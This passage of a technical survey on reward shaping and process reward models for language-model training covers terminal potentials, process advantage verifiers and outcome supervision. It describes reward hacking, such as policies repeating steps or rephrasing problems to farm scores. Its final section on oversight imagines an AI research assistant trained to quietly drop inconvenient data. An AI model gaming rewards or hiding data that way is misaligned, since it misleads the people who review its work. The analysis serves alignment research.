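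On this account, a potential gives the learner a first guess about how much reward lies ahead, without adding a second goal. The learner then corrects that guess as it experiences the original reward.

Wiewiora proved the equivalence for tables, extended it to related algorithms, and left continuous states for later work. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that it fails if the potential changes during training, and that starting values are hard to control when a neural network replaces the table. They also found that even a perfect potential can be of little use with the wrong starting values. On a grid of 25 by 25 squares, they used the optimal value function as the potential, so that good moves earned zero and bad moves earned less. The learner quickly settled on a good route when all table entries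 started at 0 or 0.01, but had not done so after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or at −1. If the entries start at −1, a bad move that earns more than −1 can look like an improvement, and the learner keeps repeating it.

Developers usually train language models by adjusting the policy directly, without a table of Q-values, but a similar result holds. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the shaped rewards from prefix sₜ onwards add up to R − Φ(sₜ). Here R is the final verdict, and Φ(sₜ) is what researchers call a baseline, a number that depends only on the prefix. When each step's update is scaled by R − Φ(sₜ), the baseline can make the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

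### Where a run ends

The policy does not control where a run begins, but it often partly controls where the run ends. Ng and colleagues avoid this difficulty in the undiscounted version of their theorem by assuming that every run finishes in the same absorbing state, which it never leaves and where it earns no further reward. The leftover potential is then the same for all runs. Many tasks have several endings, and Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* how the guarantee can fail for them.

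In Grześ's example, an agent can move to one of two goals. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with a potential of 0, so the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first goal and 100 + 10γ for the second. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent does better under the shaped reward by choosing the goal with no real reward. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move, but the two states just before the goals could also have misleading potentials, which would cause the same problem one step earlier. The solution is to set Φ = 0 at the end of every run while still subtracting the potential of the state before it. If the potential has been rising, this last subtraction cancels the shaping reward the agent gained from the rise.

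The rule also applies when a time limit stops a run. Suppose a language model reaches its length limit without giving an answer, and the verdict is 0. Say the potential is 0.5 at the start and 0.9 at the cut-off. If the response keeps the last potential, its total reward is 0.4. A finished wrong answer with an end potential of zero gets −0.5. Both responses have a verdict of 0, but training would favour reaching the limit over finishing with a wrong answer.

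Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, state a more general condition, under which the end potential may differ between runs as long as the leftover terms do not depend on the action the agent is choosing. Their method, based on this condition, gives the agent bonuses as usual until the last step, then subtracts all earlier bonuses, adjusted for discounting. They prove that this preserves the optimal policies as long as no bonus depends on later actions.

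One test of the recipe used a small grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus rewarded visits to places the agent had seldom been in that run. With the largest bonus tested, an agent that kept its bonuses took 6.07 million steps to learn the task and then averaged 62 moves per run. An agent with no bonus never learned it. Neither did an agent using the plain recipe, apparently because the large deduction at the end made the last part of every run look bad. A version that first subtracted the average bonus from each payment learned the task in 1.26 million steps and averaged 51 moves. So two reward schemes with the same optimal policies can produce very different results when training time is limited.

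### Potentials that change during training

Developers may retrain a step-scoring model while the policy is learning, and recent papers differ on whether the theorem still applies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) says the guarantee still holds, relying on a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses a prediction of how much text is still to come as its potential, recommends keeping the predictor fixed because the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the predictor changes along with the policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also describes the classical guarantee as applying to fixed potentials.

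Devlin and Kudenko let the potential Φ depend on time as well as on the state, so the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t). The intermediate terms still cancel in the discounted sum over a run, because the potential added on arrival at a state is the same one subtracted on departure. They also cancel for a language model's response if the developer scores every prefix with one saved copy of the scoring model, and the next batch can use a newer copy. If the scoring model changes partway through a response, the terms may no longer cancel. For example, if the old copy scores a prefix 0.6 on arrival and the updated copy scores it 0.4 on departure, the total reward includes an extra 0.2 that is unrelated to the task.

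Even when the sums cancel, the policy has to learn from step rewards that change over time. Devlin and Kudenko's result covers which policies are optimal at the end, not how smoothly training reaches them, so the caution in *Length Value Model* is reasonable as practical advice.

### Every step reward on text is a difference of potentials

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual way to treat text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the prefix, each action adds one token, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

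A bicycle can reach the same spot by many routes. A prefix has only one history, because the prefix is itself the record of how the policy got there. This has a surprising consequence for the theorem. Take any step reward f at all, set Φ(s₀) = 0, and let Φ(s) be the sum of the step rewards along the single path from the prompt to s. When the policy adds a step that takes it from s to s′, the sum grows by the reward for that step, so

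Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = f(step)

Every step reward on text therefore has the potential-based form. For example, a reward of 5 points for each use of the word "therefore" is the change in a potential equal to 5 times the number of uses so far. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues note the underlying fact that every reward is independent of the path in a graph where at most one path joins any two states. Forbes and colleagues similarly observe that any reward is already a difference of potentials at every step except the last.

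For text, whether step rewards leave the goal unchanged depends on the potential Φ at the end of the response, not just on the form of the reward. The shaping rewards for a complete response add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), and Φ(start) is the same for all responses to one prompt. If Φ(end) is also the same for all of them, the step rewards do not change the ranking of policies.

If the step rewards have different sums for two complete responses to the same prompt, they would reverse some possible outcome judge's preference between them. Suppose the step rewards add up to 0.6 for one response and 0.2 for another, and a judge gives the responses 0.7 and 1. The judge prefers the second, but the combined scores are 1.3 and 1.2, so training would favour the first. Equal sums never change the order because they raise both scores by the same amount. For text, a step reward is therefore harmless under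 every judge exactly when its sum is the same for every complete response to the same prompt.

An invented example shows how much the end of a response matters. A step-scoring model gives the prompt 0.5. The judge gives 1 to a response that ends with the right answer and 0 to a very convincing response that ends with a wrong one. The step-scoring model would rank the two finished responses the other way round, giving 0.3 to the right one and 0.95 to the wrong one.

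| Potential at the end | Total for the right answer | Total for the wrong answer | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 |
| The model's own scores | 1 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.35 |
| The model's own scores, with step rewards counted double | 1 + 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.6 | 0 + 2 × (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.9 | −0.3 |

If the end potential is zero, the right answer's total reward stays 1 point above the wrong answer's, however bad the intermediate scores were. If the end potential is the model's own score, the lead shrinks to 0.35. Giving the step rewards more weight shrinks it further. The lead disappears at a weight of about 1.54, and at a weight of 2 the wrong answer earns 0.9 while the right answer earns 0.6.

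Even at a weight of 1, where every right answer in this example still earns more than every wrong one, the ranking of policies can change. A policy that is always right but ends on a score of 0.3 earns an average reward of 0.8. One that is right only half the time but always ends on a score of 0.95 earns an average reward of 0.95, so training would favor this more persuasive policy.

An end potential that predicted the verdict perfectly would be harmless. It would be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so the right answer's lead would double from 1 to 2, which affects the ranking no more than multiplying the reward by 2. An end potential can therefore change the ranking only where it differs from the outcome judge's verdict by more than a change of scale. The difference can be an error, as in the table, or it could be a correction, for instance if a model gave a low final score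 to a solution that had copied its answer from a file. Setting Φ(end) to zero prevents both errors and corrections, so a copied solution keeps its full lead over an honest failure whatever scores its steps received.

### End potentials in recent training methods

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to score the quality of reasoning and uses it alongside an answer checker. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns 0.8 plus up to 0.2 depending on the reasoning score. The paper presents this as potential-based shaping and offers a proof that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But when the paper sums the shaping rewards, the score of the finished response remains in the total, and the proof doesn't require that term to be the same for all responses.

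With the answer checker alone, any policy that always gets the right answer is optimal. With the extra score, such a policy is optimal only if its reasoning also scores as high as possible, so the set of optimal policies has changed. No wrong answer can earn more than a right one, but a less accurate policy can earn a higher average reward. A policy with 90% accuracy and the highest reasoning scores averages 0.9, while one with 100% accuracy and the lowest scores averages 0.8. Changing the set of optimal policies also lets the method favour clear and efficient reasoning over redundant reasoning with the same answer, as its designers intended. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.0%, compared with 44.0% for one trained with the answer checker alone. The scoring model was trained on comparisons between correct solutions, so its scores included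 information that the answer checker could not supply.

*TACO* (2026) makes a more careful claim. It trains agents to use tools and rewards each tool call by how much the call improves the answer the agent would give if it had to stop there. The paper states the theorem with the condition that the end potential is zero. It also notes that its training algorithm rescales rewards within groups of responses and does not apply them as exact step-by-step potentials, and it calls the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

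Summing the step rewards can also cancel the effect of shaping. If shaping with a zero end potential adds −Φ(start) to every response's score in basic GRPO, subtracting the group's average removes that term, and the policy's updates are the same as they would be without the step scores. The step rewards can help only if the algorithm applies them to the steps where they arise.

### Raw scores and repeated steps

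A developer may also reward the policy with each step's score directly, instead of the change from the previous score. Suppose a model gives a step 0.9, and the policy writes that step ten times, with the score staying at 0.9 each time. With raw scores, the ten copies earn a total reward of 10 × 0.9 = 9. With differences, each copy after the first earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

In this example, a correct final answer is worth only 1. Under raw scores, a short solution with three steps scored 0.9 each and a correct answer earns 3.7, so the policy earns more by repeating itself and then giving a wrong answer. Researchers have since seen training runs in which raw step scores rewarded repetition. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general problem that bonuses for every step can favour longer runs or delay the ending. A single bonus for reaching a milestone does not accumulate in this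 way, though it can still change which runs earn the most.

Shifting every score by a constant does not solve the problem. If the developer subtracts 1 from every score, the step scored 0.9 earns −0.1, and each further step lowers the total reward even if it is useful. The policy then has a reason to stop early.

Any step reward on text can be written as a difference of potentials, including raw scores. For raw scores, the potential is the running total, which depends on how many steps the policy writes. When scores lie between 0 and 1 and the policy is rewarded only for changes in score, the step rewards for a response of any length add up to between −1 and 1. This limits the damage from repetition but does not make the rewards harmless. If each repeat raises the score slightly, for example from 0.90 to 0.91, the policy keeps the increase unless the last step cancels it.

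## How the same verdict can teach faster

A value function learned from final verdicts can help a policy in several ways. An algorithm can use it as a baseline, substitute its predictions for a verdict that has not arrived, add them to the reward, or use them to choose which partial solutions to continue. Errors in the value function cause different problems in each case. The largest speedups reported below come from a method that adds a second policy's value function to the reward, and they depend on a detail of how training assigns credit.

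### Four uses of one value function

A baseline V̂(s) is a learned estimate of the value of prefix s. The update for step t then uses R − V̂(sₜ) instead of the verdict R, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time from some prefix. Without a baseline, every success raises the probability of whatever step the policy took, and failures change nothing. With a baseline of 0.9, each success counts +0.1 and each failure −0.9, so routine successes hardly change the policy.

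The average update is the same in both cases. To see why, average the gradient term over the steps that the policy might take next:

Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so any changes to them sum to zero. A baseline that depends only on the prefix multiplies this zero and drops out of the average. A bad baseline can therefore make the updates noisier without biasing them.

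Bootstrapping is riskier, because it replaces part of the verdict with a prediction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a formula that covers both uses. Let δₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ) be the change in the prediction at step t, with R taking the place of the prediction at the end of the response. Leaving out discounting, the credit for step t is

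δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V̂(sₜ), the unbiased baseline version. At λ = 0, a step's credit is only the change in the prediction from before the step to after it.

Suppose that V̂ overrates confident phrasing. A useless but confident sentence raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.7, where it stays until the verdict arrives, while the true chance of success remains 0.5. The sentence should get no credit on average. In this invented case it gets the following:

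| λ | Average credit if the verdict comes 1 step later | Average credit if it comes 10 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

More attempts do not remove this bias, so Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise. They warn that it can lead training to a solution that is not even locally optimal. In their experiments with simulated walking robots, values of λ below 1 still worked best, because a reasonably accurate value function removes much of the noise and adds little bias.

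In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) examined the value function, or critic, of a 7-billion-parameter language model during training on competition mathematics and found its predictions biased. They replaced the critic with fresh rollouts from each prefix, which give noisy but unbiased estimates. This is easy with language models because generation can restart from any prefix, whereas a robot that has fallen over cannot return to its state before the fall.

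The third use adds the predictions to the reward. The policy can then learn to pursue errors in V̂, unless the developer rewards only changes in V̂ and sets the end potential to zero.

Search does not change the policy, so a misleading score may make it miss a correct answer on one problem, but does not train the policy to produce more of whatever caused the misleading score.

### Rewarding progress under a second policy

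Setlur and colleagues wanted to know why automatically labelled PRMs had been disappointing as rewards, with gains over ORMs of only 1 to 2% in earlier work. Their answer was that developers had been rewarding the wrong quantity under the wrong policy. They proposed scoring each step by an effective reward:

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

Here π is the policy in training, or base policy, and μ is the prover policy. The first term is the expected verdict if π finishes the work after step a, and α weights A^μ, the step's advantage under μ. A model trained to predict A^μ is called a process advantage verifier (PAV). An answer key supplies the verdicts used in both terms.

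The simplest choice of prover is the base policy itself, but in training this adds nothing. Because Q^π(s, a) = V^π(s) + A^π(s, a), setting μ = π gives

Q^π(s, a) + αA^π(s, a) = V^π(s) + (1 + α)A^π(s, a)

V^π(s) is the same for every step the policy might take from that prefix, so it acts as a baseline. The remaining update is the outcome-only update multiplied by 1 + α, and a higher learning rate would have the same effect. Rollouts from the base policy can still reduce noise or avoid a critic's bias, as in *VinePPO*, but they do not change the average direction of outcome-only training.

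The advantage can matter in search even when μ = π, because search compares steps from different prefixes. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with beam search, which extends several partial solutions and keeps only the best few. Two prefixes have values of 0.60 and 0.30, and the policy proposes three steps from each. The last column adds the two scores with α = 1.

| Prefix value | Q^π after the step | A^π of the step | Sum |
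|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

If the search can keep two partial solutions, ranking by Q^π alone selects the steps scored 0.70 and 0.55. Both come from the first prefix, and one of them lowered the chance of success. Ranking by the sum selects one step from each prefix, including the step that made the most progress. This sacrifices some immediate chance of success to keep a different approach available.

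### Crediting each step alone

Pan and colleagues write the usual objective for step-level rewards as the expected sum of all the rewards in a response. In that setting, the credit for a step includes every reward that comes after it. If the rewards are a prover's advantages, this removes the prover's influence. For text, each advantage is a difference between two values,

A^μ(sₜ, aₜ) = V^μ(sₜ₊₁) − V^μ(sₜ)

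and the value of a finished response is its verdict R. Adding the advantages from step t to the end therefore leaves R − V^μ(sₜ). With the verdict itself included, the total credit for step t is

R + α[R − V^μ(sₜ)] = (1 + α)R − αV^μ(sₜ)

The last term is a baseline, so the average update is again 1 + α times the outcome-only update whichever prover the developer chose, and the prover affects only the noise. The same arithmetic applies to *TACO*, which rewards tool calls by the change in the quality of the answer an agent would give if it stopped. These rewards add up to the quality of the last answer minus that of the first.

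A prover can therefore change the direction of learning only if each step receives its own A^μ without the later ones. Setlur and colleagues' formulas have this property. Their objective averages A^μ over the prefixes that the previous version of the policy reached, and the gradient holds those prefixes fixed. This leaves out the current step's effect on which prefixes come up later, so the step gets no credit or blame for later advantages.

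The training setup in the paper's appendix is also consistent with each step's credit including only that step's advantage. Setlur and colleagues used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a value network only as a baseline. At each prefix, the network predicted the average of Q^π + αA^μ over the possible next steps, which is the correct baseline for this kind of credit. If they had summed the advantages to the end, the network would have needed to predict (1 + α)V^π − αV^μ, the average credit at a prefix.

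In the earlier fraction problem, a policy lost 0.63 for a wrong expansion and gained 0.9 after repairing it. The gain offsets the penalty on the expansion only if training sums the rewards. When training credits each step separately, the gain goes to the steps that made the repair, and the expansion keeps its penalty. The policy can then learn from a single attempt that the expansion was a mistake, even if the attempt ended well.

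The effective reward does not guarantee that a policy that is optimal for the final verdict will stay optimal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy always succeeds after step A and succeeds 90% of the time after step B. The prover is bad at the method that A begins, so it succeeds 20% of the time after A and 60% after B. With α = 5, B's effective reward exceeds A's by −0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 1.9. Training would therefore move the policy towards B, where it fails 10% of the time. Favouring B does no harm if the policy always succeeds after either step, as it might on a problem with several good methods.

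Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, calculated how much such short-sighted training can lose when the learner receives an approximate value function, for example one learned from an expert's demonstrations. As Ng and colleagues had noted, looking one step ahead is enough if the function is exactly that of the best policy. If the function is wrong by ε, a learner that looks only one step ahead can do worse than the best policy by an amount of order γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Looking k steps ahead reduces the limit on the loss to order γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). For γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying ε falls from 9 at one step to about 0.54 at ten.

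Looking all the way to the end removes the dependence on the approximate values, but Sun and colleagues point out that the learner's problem is then as hard as the original one. The same trade-off applies to the prover. Training every step only on its own reward is called myopic optimisation, and some researchers propose it as a safety method. Setlur and colleagues' effective reward is only partly myopic, because Q^π still depends on the final verdict. But the weights that worked best in their training runs, α = 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, put most of the emphasis on the prover.

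### Choosing a prover

Setlur and colleagues give the example of solving 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. The base policy sometimes starts correctly, by eliminating y, and sometimes starts by wrongly concluding that 10x + 9y = 25. It usually fails after either start, so its own advantages are close to zero. A very strong prover reaches x = 1, y = 7 after either start, because it recovers from the mistake by starting again, so its advantages are also close to zero. A prover of intermediate ability succeeds only after the correct start, so its advantages give the base policy a useful signal.

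They tested this on a toy task. A small network had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden run of five tokens, and the outcome judge gave 1 if the whole run appeared and 0 otherwise. The prover was a simple program with adjustable strength, and they used nearly exact values to exclude errors from a learned verifier. With a well-chosen prover, training reached 100% accuracy in under 1,000 iterations, while outcome-only training needed more than 10,000. Provers outside a middle range of strength gave no improvement, because weak ones could not complete the hidden run even from a good beginning and strong ones completed it from almost any beginning.

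Setlur and colleagues also state two general conditions. A useful prover must distinguish between the steps that the base policy takes, and its judgments must not conflict too much with the base policy's own advantages. Their theorem says that one small update raises the policy's average value by at least a constant times

η · (Var[A^μ] + E[A^μA^π])

where η is the learning rate, and the variance and average run over the base policy's possible next steps. The theorem assumes exact values and separate adjustable parameters for every prefix.

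The variance term does not hold up under a direct calculation. A small update of this kind changes the probability of step a by η · π(a | s) times the amount by which its effective reward exceeds the average. Multiplying that change by A^π(s, a) and adding over the steps gives the improvement at a prefix:

η · (E[(A^π)²] + αE[A^μA^π])

The first term is the improvement from outcome-only training, so the prover's immediate contribution is entirely in the second term. Setlur and colleagues' published proof obtains the variance of A^μ using an inequality with a reversed sign. If the base policy's chance of success barely depends on its next step, one update cannot raise that chance much, even if the prover distinguishes sharply between the steps.

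Their two conditions still make sense when restated in terms of E[A^μA^π], which is the correlation between the two sets of advantages multiplied by their standard deviations. A prover therefore helps if it agrees with the base policy about which steps are better and separates them more clearly. Suppose the base policy chooses equally often between two steps, then succeeds 2% of the time after the first and never after the second. Its advantages are +0.01 and −0.01, so E[(A^π)²] is 0.0001. If a prover succeeds 60% of the time after the first step and never after the second, E[A^μA^π] is 0.003. With α = 1, the update in this invented example is 31 times as effective as outcome-only training with the same learning rate.

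A prover can also be weaker overall than the policy it teaches, as long as its chance of success changes between the steps that the base policy is choosing from. A strong model's chance of success may not change between those steps if it ignores the partial solution and solves the problem its own way.

### Tests on Gemma models

Setlur and colleagues tested PAVs with Google's Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the MATH competition problems. In the search experiments, the prover was a best-of-4 version of the base policy. They compared beam search using the effective reward with a common method that generates complete solutions and chooses one with an ORM. Search with PAVs was about 10 percentage points more accurate for the two smaller models and 8 for the largest. It reduced computation by 1.5 to 5 times according to the abstract, but by 5 to 10 times according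 to the results section.

Best-of-4 did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32 as a prover for the 2-billion-parameter model. When the team used the Gemma models as provers for one another, the 9-billion model was the most useful prover for the 27-billion model, ahead of the 27-billion model itself.

Some of the gain in search may come from correcting errors in the estimates of Q^π. At every step, the effective reward predicted the base policy's final verdict more accurately than the learned Q^π did. This could not happen if the Q^π values were exact, because Q^π is by definition the probability that the base policy will succeed, and no other score computed from the same prefix can predict success better. The PAV probably supplied information that the Q^π model had not learned from its own data.

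The team began reinforcement learning with 2- and 9-billion-parameter models that they had fine-tuned on the models' own correct solutions. Adding the PAV's scores to the outcome reward raised final accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome-only training, according to the main text, though the appendix gives 6 points for the 9-billion model. The 2-billion model reached the accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth as many iterations, and the 9-billion model in about a fifth. Final accuracy was close to 26% for the smaller model and 56% for the larger, and varied by less than 0.3 points across three runs of each.

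The original fine-tuned 2-billion model was the best prover for both policies. The PAV continued to help even though it stayed fixed throughout training and both policies soon became stronger than the prover. An outcome-only update penalises every step of a failed solution, whereas the PAV can reward a step that made progress before a later mistake. Policies trained with a PAV also produced more varied solutions. Given up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2-billion model trained with a PAV was more likely to find a correct answer. With 64 or more attempts, the model trained on outcomes alone did worse than the original fine-tuned model, which had neither reinforcement learning nor the extra training on its own correct solutions.

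The sixfold figure counts training iterations and excludes the data needed to build the PAV. For each base policy, the team estimated values for more than 300,000 prefixes with 20 rollouts each, or at least 6 million rollouts. The 2-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning run had 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 32, or about 320,000 responses if the batch size counts responses. A developer who reuses the PAV for several runs, or also uses it for search, may make up for the extra rollouts. For a single run of this size, the result shows that the policy needed fewer updates, but not that it needed fewer verdicts in total.

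The form of the reward mattered as much as the prover. When the team rewarded the policy with a strong prover's Q-values instead of its advantages, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Restating a question makes no progress, so its A^μ is about zero, but its Q^μ is high. Setlur and colleagues write in the main text that the policies produced only rephrasings, but the samples in their appendix continue with a short attempt at an answer. One correctly gives 5n + 10 as the sum of five consecutive integers starting at n. Another gives 104,005 as the number of ways to choose a committee of 4 from 25 people, but the correct number is 12,650.

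This should not have happened with exact updates over every possible step, because Q^μ and A^μ differ only by V^μ(s), a baseline that doesn't change the average update. Real training uses only the steps that the policy samples. If nearly every step gets a large positive score and the learned baseline is imperfect, training can reinforce a step simply because the policy took it. Using advantages removes most of that score before the update.

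The team also tried to make strong provers useful by giving more credit for solutions that needed fewer remaining steps, so that a step that made progress would score higher. The result was still worse than with the weak prover. The strong prover tended to ignore the partial solution and write its own, so it needed about the same number of steps from any prefix.

### How much data final verdicts require

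Separate theoretical work examines whether learning from final outcomes needs more data in principle than learning from step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared two datasets of the same attempts, one with a true reward for every step and one with only the total for each attempt. They showed that a learner with only the totals can fit step rewards whose sums match those totals as closely as possible, then use any existing method that needs step rewards.

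With n attempts of H steps each, the error in a policy's estimated average reward is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(m/δ) / n)

Here m is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage and is large if the policy often takes steps that were rare in the data. If C stays the same, a task twice as long needs at most about eight times as many attempts for the same bound. Outcome supervision is no harder "up to polynomial factors in horizon" in the sense that the number of attempts needed grows as a power of the task's length rather than exponentially.

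The result is surprising because errors can cancel in a total. A fitted reward might be 0.3 too high for the first step and 0.3 too low for the second. Jia and colleagues show that such errors are hard to miss when different beginnings lead to the same state and continue in different ways. The data then combine the same beginning with several endings, and the errors will not cancel in all of the totals.

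In text, two different beginnings never lead to the same prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-by-token generation, coverage of individual steps essentially becomes coverage of whole responses, so C can be enormous. In their analysis, the same problem affects learning from step labels, and outcome labels are still not much worse. But for language models, the formula gives little guarantee about how many attempts either method needs.

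The comparison also assumes that the step rewards add up to the same total. A human label that rejects a faulty line in a solution with the right answer violates this assumption, because it disagrees with the total. The theorem covers how efficiently a learner can use one set of verdicts, but not whether people who read the steps would have given different ones.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function A^μ of any prover policy μ can serve as a process reward. A policy's expected sum of A^μ equals its expected verdict minus the prover's, which is constant, so maximising the sum also maximises the expected verdict. They show that using Q-values as rewards, by contrast, can lead to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward. They cite Setlur and colleagues' method as an example of advantage-based rewards, but Jia and colleagues' guarantee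 applies to a policy that maximises the whole sum. It does not cover training that credits each step with its own A^μ alone, which is the version in which the choice of prover changes what the policy learns.

Jia and colleagues' first result is for data collected in advance. A policy that learns from its own attempts also has to find good steps to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case. The amount of data it needs grows with H³ and with a measure of how varied the reachable situations are. The algorithm has to fit the rewards and the value function together, because if it fits a reward model first and then explores using that model, it can get stuck in situations that never reveal the model's mistakes.

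Chen and colleagues also found problems for which final outcomes are much less informative than step rewards. One has only two steps and a reward that depends on d unknown numbers. Known methods need a number of attempts that grows roughly with d² when they get a reward after each step, but any method that gets only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. This lower bound applies to any learner that sees only outcomes, including one that first uses them to train a PRM. Step scores learned from verdicts can help a policy make better use of those verdicts, but on such a problem they cannot replace rewards that someone observed at each step.

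## The argument that outcome-distilled rewards add no oversight

Suppose a developer trains an AI research assistant to run experiments and write them up. A reviewer reads only the finished report and accepts or rejects it. Some measurements do not fit the hypothesis, and the assistant can either keep them or quietly drop them. If the reviewer tends to accept the cleaner reports, training on the verdicts will encourage the assistant to drop data. Step scores learned from the same verdicts should not be expected to prevent this, and the argument for that has three premises:

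1. A step score learned from final verdicts estimates the judge's expected verdict.
2. If the developer uses the score as a proper potential, policies keep the ranking that the judge's verdicts give them.
3. A signal that never departs from the judge's ranking cannot mark down what the judge accepts.

If all three are true, the step scores add no oversight.

### Support for the premises

The first premise describes what the developers of these scores are trying to build. Setlur and colleagues write that process rewards should "indirectly maximize" the final score, and they contrast this with the older view that such rewards should measure whether a step is correct. They don't want to discourage the trivial or even incorrect steps that a policy may need to reach the right answer.

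In practice, the scores contain errors, but these are usually errors in predicting the verdict. Hard labels overestimate the expected verdict. Yuan and colleagues expect soft labels to underestimate it on difficult problems, because a weak model rarely finds the right answer even from a good start. Correcting either error improves the prediction of what the judge will accept.

The second premise follows from the shaping theorem if the potential is zero at the end of every response. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition on the total process reward that follows an action, not the score of a single step. Maximising this total also maximises the final outcome, unless an action with a worse outcome has the highest total or ties for it.

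Approximate scores can break the condition. Jia and colleagues consider step rewards that approximate a prover's advantages with a typical (root-mean-square) error of e, for responses of H steps. They show that a policy that maximises the sum of these rewards falls short of the best possible average verdict by at most 2H√C · e, where C again measures coverage, but for the policy that the data cover worst. With invented values of H = 10, C = 4 and e = 0.01, the limit is 0.4, which is large for verdicts between 0 and 1. Errors in the scores can therefore change the ranking, but there is no general reason for them to change it in the direction the designer wants.

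In premise 3, a reward marks down behaviour only if it ranks that behaviour lower than the judge did. A proper potential does give negative rewards to some steps in accepted work, such as the wrong expansion in the fraction problem, but this doesn't contradict the premise, because later rewards cancel the penalty if the solution still succeeds.

A second version of the argument does not depend on potentials. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how much a learning algorithm can infer about a designer's true reward from data such as expert demonstrations or comparisons. They prove that if two true rewards would produce the same data, nothing computed from that data can distinguish them. For example, one designer may want the assistant to keep awkward measurements, while another wants only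 convincing reports. If both rely on the same reviewer, they get the same verdicts and therefore the same step scores. This holds however the developer uses the scores, provided that the scores contain no other information about the designer's wishes.

### The dropped data

Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer accepts 50% of the reports that keep the awkward data and 90% of those that drop it, and that the assistant initially drops it half the time. Before the assistant chooses, the probability of acceptance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. The table compares the credit each choice gets in training from the final verdict alone, with 0.7 as a baseline, and from an exact step score.

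| Choice | Credit from the final verdict | Credit from an exact step score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the data | +0.3 in 90% of reports, −0.7 in 10% | +0.2 every time |
| Keep the data | +0.3 in 50% of reports, −0.7 in 50% | −0.2 every time |

The two methods give the same credit on average. For example, the average credit for dropping data is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.2. Training on verdicts alone would therefore teach the assistant the same fault, but more slowly, because half of the honest reports get positive credit. A learner comparing acceptance rates would need about nine reports of each kind before the difference was twice its standard error, while one report of each kind is enough with exact step scores.

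Honest reports earn even less as the assistant drops data more often. When it drops data 90% of the time, the expected verdict before the choice is 0.86, so dropping data earns only 0.04 and keeping it earns −0.36.

Now suppose the designer, if fully informed, would reject every report with dropped data and accept half of the others. Starting from the even mix, the correct credit would be −0.25 for dropping data and +0.25 for keeping it. The exact step score has the wrong sign for both, and more rollouts would only make the developer more certain of the wrong numbers.

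Most objections to this argument point to real benefits of step scores, so it helps to ask where each benefit comes from. A benefit may come from new information about the designer's intentions, because someone who knows them has judged more of the assistant's behaviour. It may instead come from asking the same judge for more verdicts, or from knowledge gained elsewhere, such as in a model's pretraining.

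### What the scoring model already knows

A step-scoring model usually starts as a language model trained on a lot of text, some of it about research misconduct. It might therefore give dropped data a lower score than the reviewer's verdicts justify. There is some precedent for this, since the strong models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) often became more accurate than the weaker models whose labels they were trained on. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a 60% accurate student that reaches 75% after learning from a 70% accurate teacher. It attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student already had knowledge the teacher lacked.

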